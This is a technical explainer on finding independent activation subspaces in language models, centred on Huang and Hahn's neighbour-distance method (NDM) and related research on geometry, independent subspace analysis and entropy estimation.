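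They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B, an open language model, got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right. They moved its activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the entire layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 questions right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a geometric structure without being able to do the task it seems suited to.

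The circles support the idea that related values share a small subspace, but they fit less well with the idea that these values are strictly mutually exclusive. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" falls between Sunday and Monday, as one would expect of a continuous quantity rather than seven separate features. Engels and colleagues also found few interpretable features of this kind and say they do not know why. Their search may have missed some, most may need more than two dimensions, or there may not be many.

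### Transformers trained on several hidden processes

The toy network only had to copy its input. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) examined transformers trained to predict the next token in artificial data whose hidden structure the researchers knew exactly. They also had a different reason for expecting separate subspaces, based on how many numbers a network needs to keep track of several things at once.

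The data came from five random processes, or factors, running in parallel. Three were hidden Markov models, which move at random between three hidden states and emit one of three symbols at each step. The other two were a more general kind of process with four symbols. At each step, the five symbols together determined one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. The transformer received only the token's number, with no indication that it stood for five symbols.

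Predicting the next token well requires a belief about the current state of every factor. Suppose two factors are independent machines with two states each, and the past makes the first state 70% likely for one and 40% likely for the other. The four combinations of states then have probabilities 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18. A joint representation stores these four numbers, three of which can vary freely because they sum to 1. A factored representation stores only 0.7 and 0.4, which are enough to calculate the rest. The difference grows quickly with the number of factors. Each of the five factors in the experiment has a belief with two free numbers, so a factored representation needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint one needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

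Shai and colleagues proved that the factored form loses no information if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that once a token has appeared, one can update the belief about each factor separately. They predicted that a transformer trained on such data would use about ten dimensions, split into five perpendicular planes.

At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the activations. By the end it took 11, close to the 10 predicted for a factored representation and far below the 135 that a joint representation would need. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for a joint representation, so a second network with 480 dimensions provides stronger evidence. It had more than enough dimensions for a joint representation and still ended up close to the factored one.

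A low total does not show that each factor has its own plane, so Shai and colleagues located the factors' subspaces in two ways:

1. They varied the symbols of one factor while holding the other four fixed. They then subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting and applied PCA to what remained, which varied only because of that factor.
2. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the true beliefs from the activations, and took the directions that the regression used for each factor. This also works when factors depend on each other and no one can vary them separately. However, a successful regression is compatible with overlapping subspaces.

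Their overlap score is again the trace of PP′, here divided by the dimension of the smaller subspace so that it runs from 0 to 1. Over training, the overlap between the planes spanned by each factor's two main directions fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors. Further directions, which carried little variance, continued to overlap. Training must have separated the planes, because the factors' subspaces overlapped substantially in the untrained network, which had the same number of dimensions. Without that comparison, a low score could have been an effect of the large space, since two random planes in 120 dimensions would have an overlap of just 0.017.

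A second test compared dimension counts. The dimensions of the five factors' subspaces added up to 14, and the activations from all five factors together had 12. Shai and colleagues interpret this as approximate orthogonality, but it shows only that the subspaces share few directions. Lines along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for example, share no direction and together span two dimensions, but the angle between them is 53 degrees. The claim of orthogonality therefore depends on the overlap measure.

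The separation began at the first step, where the network turns a token's number into a vector. After training, the table of token vectors had about 12 important directions, the number needed to give each factor's symbols their own subspace. A set of three symbols needs two dimensions, and a set of four needs three.

### When the factors are not independent

Two further experiments used factors that were not independent. In one, the factors formed a chain, and each factor's behaviour depended on the symbols of the factors before it. Their states were correlated, but the tokens still allowed a separate update for each factor, and the network again converged to about ten dimensions. Variables in language are seldom independent either, but they can still have separate subspaces if a network can use the text to track each one separately.

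The other experiment broke this condition by giving each token some probability of being replaced with a random one. The five symbols in a token are therefore either all genuine or all noise. If the symbol for one factor looks implausible, the other four are less trustworthy too, so the best beliefs about different factors depend on each other, and the factored form discards useful information.

Networks nonetheless reached roughly ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps at every noise level from 0.1% to 50%. With up to 5% noise, they stayed near ten. At higher levels, they gradually added dimensions and predicted better as a result. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are inherently biased toward factored representations, even when these make predictions somewhat less accurate. The separate beliefs may also account for most of the achievable improvement, in which case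 any model that learns gradually would learn them first. Simpler recurrent networks showed a similar but weaker tendency. One with 32 dimensions matched the transformers, while one with 64 spread its activations over about 16.

These results support Huang and Hahn's conclusion more than their premises. The experiments found nearly perpendicular subspaces for separate variables, but each subspace held graded beliefs rather than features of which only one is present at a time. The reason for sharing dimensions also differs. In the toy network, features in the same group moved apart when more dimensions were available. In the transformers, each factor's beliefs stayed mostly within two dimensions even when hundreds were available, because contexts that lead to similar predictions belong close together.

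All of this concerns small networks and synthetic data with a known number of factors. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that larger models behave the same way, because they have to represent far more information and so factoring would help them more. The researchers did not test this on a model trained on real text.

### A concept without its own subspace

Some important concepts may have no subspace to themselves. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a subspace specific to safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most of their tests concern the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than their activations.

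For each model, they took the difference between the weights before and after safety training, and used the directions in which it was largest as the candidate safety subspace. They then trained the models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and measured the share of each weight change that fell inside this subspace. The share was the same for both kinds of training, and no larger than for a random subspace of the same size.

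The candidate directions had unusually strong effects on behaviour, but not specifically on safety. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the change from training that lay in the candidate subspace, mathematics training improved accuracy more than it did with an equally large random part, and harmful training made the model more harmful. They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the candidate directions from the change. Harmfulness fell no faster than with random directions, while mathematical ability fell faster. They also report that harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions of activation space.

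This evidence is relevant to the premise that information divides into independent groups. Whether a request is harmful depends on its topic, wording and likely purpose, all of which a model also needs in order to be useful. Although "safe" and "harmful" are mutually exclusive labels, harmfulness is therefore not independent of other information, so Huang and Hahn's argument gives no reason to expect a separate subspace for it. A better search might still find a safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues report no evidence for any linear safety subspace, but the only weight subspaces they tested were derived from two kinds of safety training. A subspace of weight changes also differs from a subspace of activations.

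### Right angles in random data

Even a clear finding of right angles can mean little without a control. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token. They reported that the vector for a broad concept, such as "animal", is at right angles to the step from that concept to a narrower one, such as "mammal". They also found that the members of a category form the corners of a regular shape.

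Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, repeated the analysis with five nonsense categories, each containing around 100 unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and shapes. The directions for joy and sadness were also perpendicular, although one would expect them to be opposite. The patterns appeared even when the researchers replaced the model's token vectors with random, untrained ones.

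The cause is whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before they measure any angles. Whitening rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in all directions, which pushes them towards being perpendicular to one another. Suppose they become exactly perpendicular, and take a made-up category containing "cat", "lamp" and "Tuesday". Let their vectors be c, l and t, each of length 1, and let the category's vector be their sum. Its dot product with the difference between "cat" and "lamp" is (c + l + t)·(c − l) = 1 − 1 = 0. The category's vector is perpendicular to the difference between any two members in the same way, whatever the words mean.

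A model with more tokens than dimensions cannot make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular, but it comes close. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions averages 0 and typically deviates by about 1/√n. In the model that Park and colleagues studied, n is 2,048, so the typical deviation is about 0.02. Golechha and colleagues conclude that nearly perpendicular vectors there are not evidence of what the model learned unless their dot products are clearly closer to 0 than this.

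Their control does not contradict any premise of Huang and Hahn's argument, but it limits what can count as evidence for the conclusion. The toy network still counts, because 12 dimensions are too few for random vectors to be nearly perpendicular. The small transformers also count, because their subspaces overlapped before training. The blocks of an NDM partition are perpendicular by construction, even for random data, so their being perpendicular is not evidence for the conclusion.

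## Statistical independence as a test for a natural partition

One can divide any data into perpendicular blocks, so finding the natural partition requires another way to rank the candidates. Statisticians have long used independence for this purpose. The best partition is then the one in which knowing the contents of some blocks helps least in predicting the others.

### Total correlation

Total correlation extends mutual information to any number of parts. For parts X₁ to X_S, it is

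C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S),

which is the sum of the parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole. If two parts share information, the sum counts it twice and the total correlation is positive. It is zero only if all the parts are independent. With two parts, it equals their mutual information.

Rotating the space changes the entropies of the parts but not the entropy of the whole, because a rotation moves the points without squeezing them together or spreading them out. If a rotation lowers the sum of the parts' entropies by 1 bit, it lowers the total correlation by 1 bit too. The search therefore doesn't need to include the entropy of the full 768-dimensional space, which would be the hardest term to estimate. This would not work with every matrix, since one that halved the length of every vector would lower the entropy of every part without making the parts any less dependent.

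Suppose x and y are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The point (x, y) is then one of the four corners of a square, and the whole has an entropy of 2 bits. The entropies of the two coordinates depend on the angle of the axes:

| Rotation of the axes | Values of each coordinate | Entropy of each coordinate | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Two, with probability 1/2 each | 1 bit | 0 bits |
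| 45° | Three, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Most other angles | Four, with probability 1/4 each | 2 bits | 2 bits |

At 45°, the coordinates are (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. Exactly one of them is always zero, so you can tell from either one whether the other is zero. At 30°, the first coordinate is about 0.87x + 0.5y, which can be 1.37, 0.37, −0.37 or −1.37. Each value determines both x and y, and therefore the second coordinate.

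Ordinary correlation doesn't detect this dependence. The product of the two coordinates at 45° is (y² − x²)/2, which is always 0, so they are uncorrelated even though they share 1 bit of information. PCA can't distinguish the angles either, because the variance is 1 in every direction.

### Independent subspace analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the standard method for recovering independent signals from mixtures, such as the voices of several speakers from several microphones. Basic ICA represents each signal as a single number at any moment. Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, allowed signals with several dimensions. In electrical recordings from a pregnant woman, for example, he assigned two dimensions to the mother's heartbeat and one to that of the foetus. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) developed a version for natural images in which all signals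 have the same number of dimensions. Methods of this kind are called independent subspace analysis.

Early work in this literature already used nearest-neighbour methods. Póczos and Lőrincz (2005), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances*, looked for independent subspaces by estimating entropies from the distances between sample points and their nearest neighbours. Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues (2004), in *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information*, rotated data two axes at a time to minimize a nearest-neighbour estimate of mutual information, then grouped the directions that still depended on each other.

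The main ideas behind NDM are therefore about 20 years old, although Huang and Hahn do not cite the work on independent subspaces. Their contribution is to apply these ideas to language models, whose activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and to test the results against what researchers already know about the models.

A search can sometimes find the individual directions first and then group them into subspaces. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2006), in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved that this works under certain conditions, for instance if each source has an elliptically symmetric distribution. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, tried three standard ICA algorithms on mixtures of a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional source. None recovered the original directions in any of 100 runs, but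 two still separated the sources into the right subspaces.

### When the partition is unique

If several very different partitions were equally independent, independence would give no reason to consider one more natural than the others. Independence alone also cannot determine the number of blocks. Merging two blocks lowers the total correlation by the mutual information between them, so a single block containing the whole space always has the minimum total correlation, 0.

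Theis avoids this trivial answer by requiring each part to be irreducible, meaning that no linear change of coordinates can split off a smaller independent part. (Engels and colleagues also count a feature as reducible if its parts are never active together, but Theis does not.) He sketches a proof that data with finite variances and no Gaussian (bell-curve) part have exactly one such decomposition, apart from reordering the parts and changing the coordinates within each one. Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, later proved a uniqueness result for any data with finite covariance and gave an algorithm based on the proof. The data thus determine the number and sizes of the subspaces as well as their directions.

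Gaussian data are the exception. If two independent Gaussian variables have the same variance, their points form a round cloud. Every rotation gives two independent coordinates, so the total correlation is always 0 and cannot identify the original variables. Theis's general theorem identifies the Gaussian part of the data as a whole but does not determine how to divide it further.

Unequal variances slightly help a method that only rotates the data. If the variances are 4 and 1, turning the axes by 45° gives two coordinates with a correlation of 0.6 and mutual information of about 0.32 bits. A search for the least dependent coordinates would return to the original axes, but so would PCA. Because all the original axes are independent, the data give no basis for grouping them into blocks.

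For language models, the more serious obstacle is that the uniqueness theorems require exact independence. Variables in text are usually at least slightly correlated, so the only decomposition that meets the strict definition may be the entire space as one block. One can still search for blocks that are as independent as possible, but Theis warns that such a decomposition is not unique and may depend on the measure of dependence and the algorithm. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether different runs or methods find the same subspaces in a language model.

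### Whitening

In the classical methods, independent parts do not have to be perpendicular in the original data. The earlier example network stores a along (1, 0) and b along (0.6, 0.8). No rotation of the raw data separates these two variables, but a rotation can separate them after whitening, which gives the data equal variance in every direction.

To see why, let A be the matrix with columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a and b are independent with variance 1. The activation is A multiplied by the vector (a, b), and its covariance matrix is AAᵀ. Whitening multiplies the activation by a matrix V chosen to make the new covariance matrix, VAAᵀVᵀ, equal to the identity. VA is then an orthogonal matrix, so its columns, which are the directions of a and b after whitening, are perpendicular. The remaining step is to find the right rotation, and *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*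 states the problem as a search for an orthogonal matrix to apply to whitened data.

The argument assumes that a and b are uncorrelated. If the data contain no strictly independent parts, the least dependent ones may still be correlated, and whitening then rules them out before the search begins. Stögbauer and colleagues point this out but still whiten by default, partly because their algorithm is much slower without it.

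NDM rotates the raw activations, so it can isolate independent parts only if the network already stores them at right angles. This is an additional assumption beyond independence. Results from the toy networks and small transformers give it some support, but nobody has established it for the whole residual stream of a large model.

Whitening would not be neutral either, because it multiplies activations along a direction with a hundredth of the typical variance by 10, which amplifies noise as well as any weak signal. Without whitening, high-variance directions dominate the distances between points, and a search may neglect the low-variance directions that also matter in GPT-2 Small.

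### From neighbour distances to entropy

Where points are densely packed, their nearest neighbours are close. Kozachenko and Leonenko turned this observation into an estimate of entropy in 1987. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, derive it in four steps:

1. For each of N sample points, find the nearest neighbour and let ε be twice the distance to it. A ball of diameter ε around the point then just reaches the neighbour.
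2. The ball contains some share of the total probability. The expected logarithm of this share depends only on N, whatever the distribution.
3. Assume that the density is constant inside the ball. The share is then the density times the ball's volume, which in d dimensions is c_d·εᵈ, where c_d is the volume of a ball of diameter 1.
4. Solve for the logarithm of the density at each point. The entropy is minus its average.

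The result is

Ĥ = (d/N) Σ log ε(i) + log c_d + ψ(N) − ψ(1),

where the sum runs over all the points and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. The factor d comes from the volume of the ball. Halving every neighbour distance lowers the entropy by d bits, which is 32 bits for a 32-dimensional subspace and 128 bits for a 128-dimensional one.

NDM minimizes a simpler quantity,

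(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n dist(ĥ_n⁽ˢ⁾, its nearest neighbour),

where ĥ_n⁽ˢ⁾ is the block of the nth rotated activation that belongs to subspace s. It adds up plain distances instead of logarithms and gives every subspace the same weight, whatever its size. Huang and Hahn call the connection to total correlation "heuristic". They also write the entropy estimate without the factor d.

Leaving out d does no harm while all subspaces have the same size, because d then multiplies every term by the same number. NDM starts with equal sizes but later merges some subspaces, after which the loss can fall while the total correlation rises. Suppose all neighbour distances are 10 in both a 128-dimensional and a 32-dimensional subspace. A rotation shortens them to 8 in the small subspace and lengthens them to 11 in the large one. The sum of the two average distances falls from 20 to 19. The estimated entropy of the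 small subspace falls by 32 × log₂(10/8) ≈ 10.3 bits, but that of the large one rises by 128 × log₂(11/10) ≈ 17.6 bits. The total correlation therefore increases by about 7.3 bits.

Huang and Hahn found a related problem with a version based on cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of vectors. The search improved the small subspaces but gave somewhat too little weight to the large ones, so they weighted each subspace by its dimension. Their main results use Euclidean distance without these weights. Euclidean distances tend to be longer in larger subspaces, which partly compensates, but they also depend on scale. Halving distances of 100 lowers the loss by 50, while halving distances of 1 lowers it by only 0.5, although both lower the entropy by d bits.

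The missing logarithm probably matters less. If a little noise blurs the corners of the square in the example, the points form clusters along each axis. A cluster with a share p of the points has neighbour distances proportional to 1/p. It contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the average over all points, so the average distance is proportional to the number of clusters, which is 2 on the original axes, 3 at 45° and 4 at most other angles. Averaging the logarithms gives the entropies of 1, 1.5 and 2 bits, plus a constant, so both measures rank the three cases in the same order.

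Entropy and plain distances disagree about rare values. A variable that takes one value 99% of the time and another 1% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but it still forms two clusters, so plain distances cannot distinguish it from a fair coin. This discrepancy shrinks in larger subspaces, because distances within a cluster are proportional to p^(−1/d), where p is the cluster's probability and d is the number of dimensions it spreads out in. If both clusters spread out in 32 dimensions, the distances in the rare one are only about 15% longer than in the common one. When distances vary so little, their logarithms are close to a linear function of the distances, which may be why Huang and Hahn found that adding the logarithm did not help.

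Any estimate of this kind also has a problem in high dimensions, because halving the typical neighbour distance in 32 dimensions takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, times as many points. Unless the activations mostly occupy far fewer dimensions, the nearest neighbour in a realistic sample is therefore far away, and the density is unlikely to be constant over that distance. A search can tolerate errors in the entropies as long as it still ranks rotations correctly, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

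Huang and Hahn measured lower mutual information between the subspaces found by NDM than between blocks of the same sizes cut along the original axes, which is the most direct evidence for the total-correlation reading. Their estimator, developed by Kraskov and colleagues, applies the same distance scale to the separate parts and to the whole, so the errors largely cancel. Kraskov and colleagues found that it gave zero for independent variables in all their tests, apart from random fluctuations, but they could not prove that it always does.

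Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, but convergence can be very slow. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the bound on the systematic error shrinks roughly as n to the power −1/(d_X + d_Y), where n is the sample size and d_X and d_Y are the dimensions of the two parts. For two 32-dimensional subspaces, halving the bound requires 2⁶⁴ times as many points. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but comparing the estimates for two partitions is safer than taking either estimate literally.

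Low mutual information between every pair of subspaces does not guarantee low total correlation either. If x and y are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then their product xy is independent of each of them. But any two of the three determine the third. Their individual entropies sum to 3 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit even though every pair has zero mutual information.

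### Whether independence is the right mark

Even a perfect measure of independence could miss distinctions that a network makes. A city's country and continent are different concepts, and a question may concern only one of them, but the country almost always determines the continent. If 16 equally likely countries are spread evenly over four continents, the country has an entropy of 4 bits, the continent has 2 bits, and the two together have only 4. A network that stored them in separate subspaces would have at least 2 bits of total correlation between them. Merging the subspaces would remove that correlation, so the merged partition would always score better on independence.

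Huang and Hahn discuss this case when they explain why they did not use RAVEL in the usual way. RAVEL is a dataset for testing whether interpretability methods can separate different attributes of the same entity. They expect a model would not "naturally" place such closely related attributes in separate subspaces, and add that NDM might merge them even if the model did separate them, so finding both attributes in one NDM subspace would not show that the model stores them together.

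It is unclear whether a model would give the continent its own subspace. Doing so would use up dimensions for something that later layers could work out from the country, but a layer that needs only the continent could then read it more easily. Shai and colleagues' transformers used a factored representation even for a chain of correlated factors, where they could still update their beliefs about each factor separately. Total correlation depends only on how the activations are distributed, so it does not measure whether such separate updates are possible.

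A partition based on independence can also split a variable that a network uses as a unit. If the tens digit and the units digit of a number vary independently and lie along different directions, minimizing total correlation puts them in separate blocks. But a later layer that compares 47 with 52 uses the whole number. Whether the digits are one variable or two depends on the computation, and the same network might use them both ways.

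The best partition could also depend on the sample of text, even for the same network. If all the French documents in a collection are contracts and all the English ones are chat messages, language and register are completely dependent. In a more varied collection, they might be nearly independent. The sample therefore has to be broad enough to avoid accidental associations.

Finally, a subspace can be independent of everything else even if no later layer uses it. Suppose an early layer records whether a word starts with a capital letter, a slightly later layer uses this information, and no layer after that reads it. The information stays in the residual stream unless some layer cancels it. If capitalization is unrelated to the other stored information, its direction is an ideal block by the standard of independence. Replacing all the later layers would not change this result, even if the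 new layers used entirely different information, because the activations at the chosen layer would stay the same, and so would their total correlation under every partition.

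## Finding the partition by minimizing distances between neighbors

Total correlation can rank partitions in principle, but searching through the rotations of a 768-dimensional space requires a score that is quick to compute and can be lowered in small steps. For this score, NDM uses the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block.

Huang and Hahn explain the idea with a three-dimensional example. Three mutually exclusive features point in different directions in the horizontal plane, and two more lie along the vertical axis. An activation combines at most one feature from each group. If the horizontal plane is one block, every activation projects onto one of three lines, so other projections are usually close by. If a vertical plane is one block, it mixes the two groups. Any height can occur with any horizontal position, so the projections spread over the whole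 plane and neighbours are farther apart.

### Nine points in a plane

Suppose x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, so that their nine combinations form a square grid. We divide the plane into two one-dimensional blocks by choosing an angle for the first axis and putting the second at right angles to it. At 0°, the first coordinate is x. Three points share each value of x, so every point has a neighbour at distance 0 along that axis. The same holds for y.

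At arctan(1/2), or about 26.6°, the first coordinate is (2x + y)/√5. The nine values of 2x + y are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The four points at 2 and 4 have a neighbour at distance 0, and the other five have one at distance 1. The mean distance is therefore 5/9 divided by √5, or about 0.25. By symmetry, the second axis gives the same value, for a sum of 0.50. Other angles work out as follows:

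| Angle of the first axis | Distinct positions on each axis | Mean distance on each axis | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 18.4° | 9 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 26.6° | 7 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 33.7° | 9 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 45° | 5 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

A point can have different neighbours in different blocks. For (1, 2), one nearest neighbour in x is (1, 0), and one in y is (0, 2). In the full plane, every point is 1 away from its nearest neighbour however the axes are rotated, so only distances within the blocks can distinguish between partitions.

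The sum is lowest at 0°, where the axes separate x from y, but it also has local minima at 26.6° and 45°, where a small turn in either direction increases it. At 45°, seven of the nine points have the same coordinate as another point on each axis. Turning the axes by 1° separates these coinciding points and raises the sum from 0.31 to 0.35. A search that only moves downhill would reach 0°, or 90°, which swaps the axes, from just 41% of starting angles.

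### The objective and one training step

With the rotation and its constraint written out, NDM looks for the matrix R that minimizes

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n ‖R_s h_n − R_s h_n*‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

Here h_n is the nth of N activations, R_s contains the rows of R for block s, and h_n* is the other activation closest to h_n in that block. Without the constraint, the search could reduce the loss to zero by setting R to zero.

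R is orthogonal, so it cannot shorten the difference between two activations, only redistribute it among the blocks. Suppose a block mostly encodes the current token, and two activations are neighbours there because they have the same token at different positions in the text. Changing R to reduce their distance in this block turns the block away from the directions that encode position, and the difference in position moves into other blocks.

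For GPT-2 Small, the procedure of Huang and Hahn goes as follows:

1. Set R to the identity matrix and divide the 768 coordinates into 24 blocks of 32.
2. Take 128 activations from a large buffer and rotate them with the current R.
3. Compare them with up to 25 × 2¹⁴ = 409,600 other activations, and record the closest one in each block. This step does not track gradients (the information on how a change in R would affect the result), which saves a great deal of memory.
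4. Recompute the distances to the recorded neighbours, now with gradients, and average them. Adjust R slightly with Adam to reduce the average. The software represents R in a form that can only produce orthogonal matrices.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. After step 20,000 of training, pause at every multiple of 8,000 steps to estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, and merge pairs that exceed a threshold.
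6. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold, or after 100,000 steps.

With 24 blocks, a single training step compares about 1.3 billion pairs of block activations. The gradient depends only on the recorded neighbours, so if a change in R brings some other activation closer, only a later search can detect it. Huang and Hahn call this an atypical optimization problem that needs more study.

### When to merge two blocks

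A variable may need more than the 32 dimensions of one block. If it fills 64, two blocks must share it, and no rotation can make those blocks independent without mixing in other variables. NDM therefore merges two blocks when the mutual information between them stays high during training. It then looks for one nearest neighbour in the merged block instead of one in each original block.

Huang and Hahn measure the mutual information with the estimator from Kraskov and colleagues, which *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains in three steps. For each point, the estimator finds the distance to the kth nearest neighbour in the two blocks together, counts the points within that distance in the first block alone, and then does the same in the second block.

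Suppose there are 1,600 points and k is 4. If 80 points, or 5%, are within the distance in each block, independence would put 5% of 5% of the points, which is 4, within it in both. That matches the 4 actually found, so the mutual information is about 0. If each block has only 20 points within the distance, independence predicts 0.25 points in both. The actual number is 16 times higher, which corresponds to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The estimator averages such comparisons over all points, with small corrections for the size of the counts:

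Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n₁ + 1) + ψ(n₂ + 1)⟩,

where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts, ψ is again the digamma function, and the angle brackets stand for the average.

*MIC* (2008) had already used mutual information for hierarchical clustering. The estimator gives about zero for independent variables, so it should rarely cause NDM to merge independent blocks. Its possible error grows with dimension, so its estimates are least reliable for large blocks formed by earlier merges.

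Before estimating the mutual information between blocks, Huang and Hahn rescale the blocks to have the same total variance. This leaves the true mutual information unchanged but reduces errors in practice. They then divide each estimate by the sum of the two blocks' dimensions, because larger blocks can hold more information and therefore share more. They treat dimension as a very rough measure of entropy, so the ratio roughly indicates what fraction of the uncertainty about one block is removed by knowing the other. With a threshold of 0.04, two blocks of 32 dimensions merge if their mutual information exceeds 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Blocks of 128 and 96 dimensions merge only above 8.96 nats.

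Dividing by the sum favours keeping small blocks apart from large ones. If each dimension counts as one unit of entropy, two identical 32-dimensional blocks share 32 units and score 32/64 = 0.5. A 32-dimensional block that depends entirely on a 128-dimensional block also shares 32 units with it but scores only 32/160 = 0.2. The same threshold therefore allows more dependence between blocks of unequal size.

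When several pairs exceed the threshold, NDM starts with the highest ratios and merges at most S/8 pairs, where S is the current number of blocks. Each block can merge at most once per round. Merging only reorders the rows of R, but it is permanent, so if an inaccurate estimate joins two blocks early on, the procedure cannot separate them later.

### Settings and cost

Besides GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The table shows the settings they selected for each model and the cost of one partition at one site (one place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 9) on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor:

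| | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting block size | 32 | 64 | 72 |
| Candidates per search | 409,600 | 409,600 | 409,600 |
| Merging threshold | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Steps between merging rounds | 8,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Approximate length of a run in steps | 80,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| H100-hours per site | 2 | 8 | 8 |

At this rate, partitioning the residual stream after each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers would take about 24 hours on one processor. Finding good settings takes more compute, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of search size, threshold and merging interval at each of four layers in GPT-2 Small, for a total of 96 partitions.

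They chose among the 24 combinations of settings by measuring how strongly the effects of patching information from known circuits were concentrated in a few blocks. The combinations scored between 0.52 and 0.71 on this measure, compared with 0.21 for blocks along the original axes. Training uses no labels, but choosing the settings this way relies on prior knowledge of what the model computes. Someone studying a model without known circuits would need another way to choose them.

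Searching more candidates generally raised the score. With a threshold of 0.04 and 8,000 steps between rounds, it rose from 0.63 with 16,384 candidates to 0.65 with five times as many and 0.71 with 25 times as many. More training steps also helped in most cases. Huang and Hahn leave open whether a fixed amount of computing time is better used for more candidates or more steps.

### Recovering known groups

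Nobody knows the correct partition in a language model, so Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on their toy networks, where they had chosen the feature groups. They gave NDM only the compressed activations h, then checked the result using the matrix RW, which shows how strongly each feature affects each rotated coordinate. In a perfect partition, the coordinates of each block depend on features from only one group.

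A simplified version of the algorithm starts with two-dimensional blocks and compares each activation with only three others from the same batch. For the network with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it began with six blocks. By the end of the first 60,000 steps, each block depended on a single group. Merging then combined them into two six-dimensional blocks, one for each group. The network had used only five dimensions per group, but blocks built from pairs of dimensions cannot have an odd number of dimensions.

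In the network with groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, one block responded to all four groups at the start, to two after 3,000 steps, and later to one. When merging began, two pairs of blocks had normalized mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49, while every other pair was below 0.03. Merging those two pairs gave the right number of blocks with the right sizes.

The loss also fell as the blocks became purer. These are the mean neighbour distances per block, where the number of points searched includes the activation itself:

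| Network | State of the blocks | Distance with 4 points | Distance with 1,024 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | Some still mixed | 0.212 | 0.011 |
| Two groups | Each depends on one group | 0.194 | 0.004 |
| Four groups | Some still mixed | 0.340 | 0.016 |
| Four groups | Each depends on one group | 0.322 | 0.004 |

The distance fell by 64% and 75% with 1,024 points, but by only 8% and 5% with four. The larger search distinguishes pure from mixed blocks far better, yet a small search during training was crucial for success, and Huang and Hahn do not know why.

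The nine-point grid suggests a possible reason. If we compare each point with one other point chosen at random, the expected sum of distances is 2.00 at 0° and 2.04 at 45°, and it never exceeds 2.11 in between. The sum is still lowest at the correct angle, 0°, but it rises by only about 0.07 on the way there from the false minimum at 45°, compared with 0.36 when we use each point's true nearest neighbour. Random differences between batches could be enough to get the optimization past such a small rise. In GPT-2 Small, however, larger searches generally worked better, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

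### Escaping local minima

Even with small searches, the toy runs often got stuck with one block that depended on two groups. Longer training and different Adam settings did not seem to help. Huang and Hahn therefore added a random re-mixing step every 3,000 steps during the first 60,000:

1. Find the block with the largest neighbour distance, using 1,024 points for accuracy.
2. Choose a partner at random, favouring blocks that have a large distance themselves and high mutual information with the first block.
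3. Multiply the rows of R for these two blocks by a random orthogonal matrix. This scrambles the two blocks with each other but leaves all the others as they were, and R stays orthogonal.

In the nine-point grid, re-mixing would mean restarting from a random angle, with a 41% chance of descending to the correct one. In the toy networks, re-mixing led to lower losses and purer blocks, but it became less effective as the number of features and dimensions grew. With two groups of 80 features in 32 dimensions, and with four groups of 40 to 160 features in 64 dimensions, a few blocks stayed mixed. The final partitions were close to the correct ones, but some block sizes were wrong. Huang and Hahn attribute these errors to the search for R, since the estimates of mutual information usually worked well.

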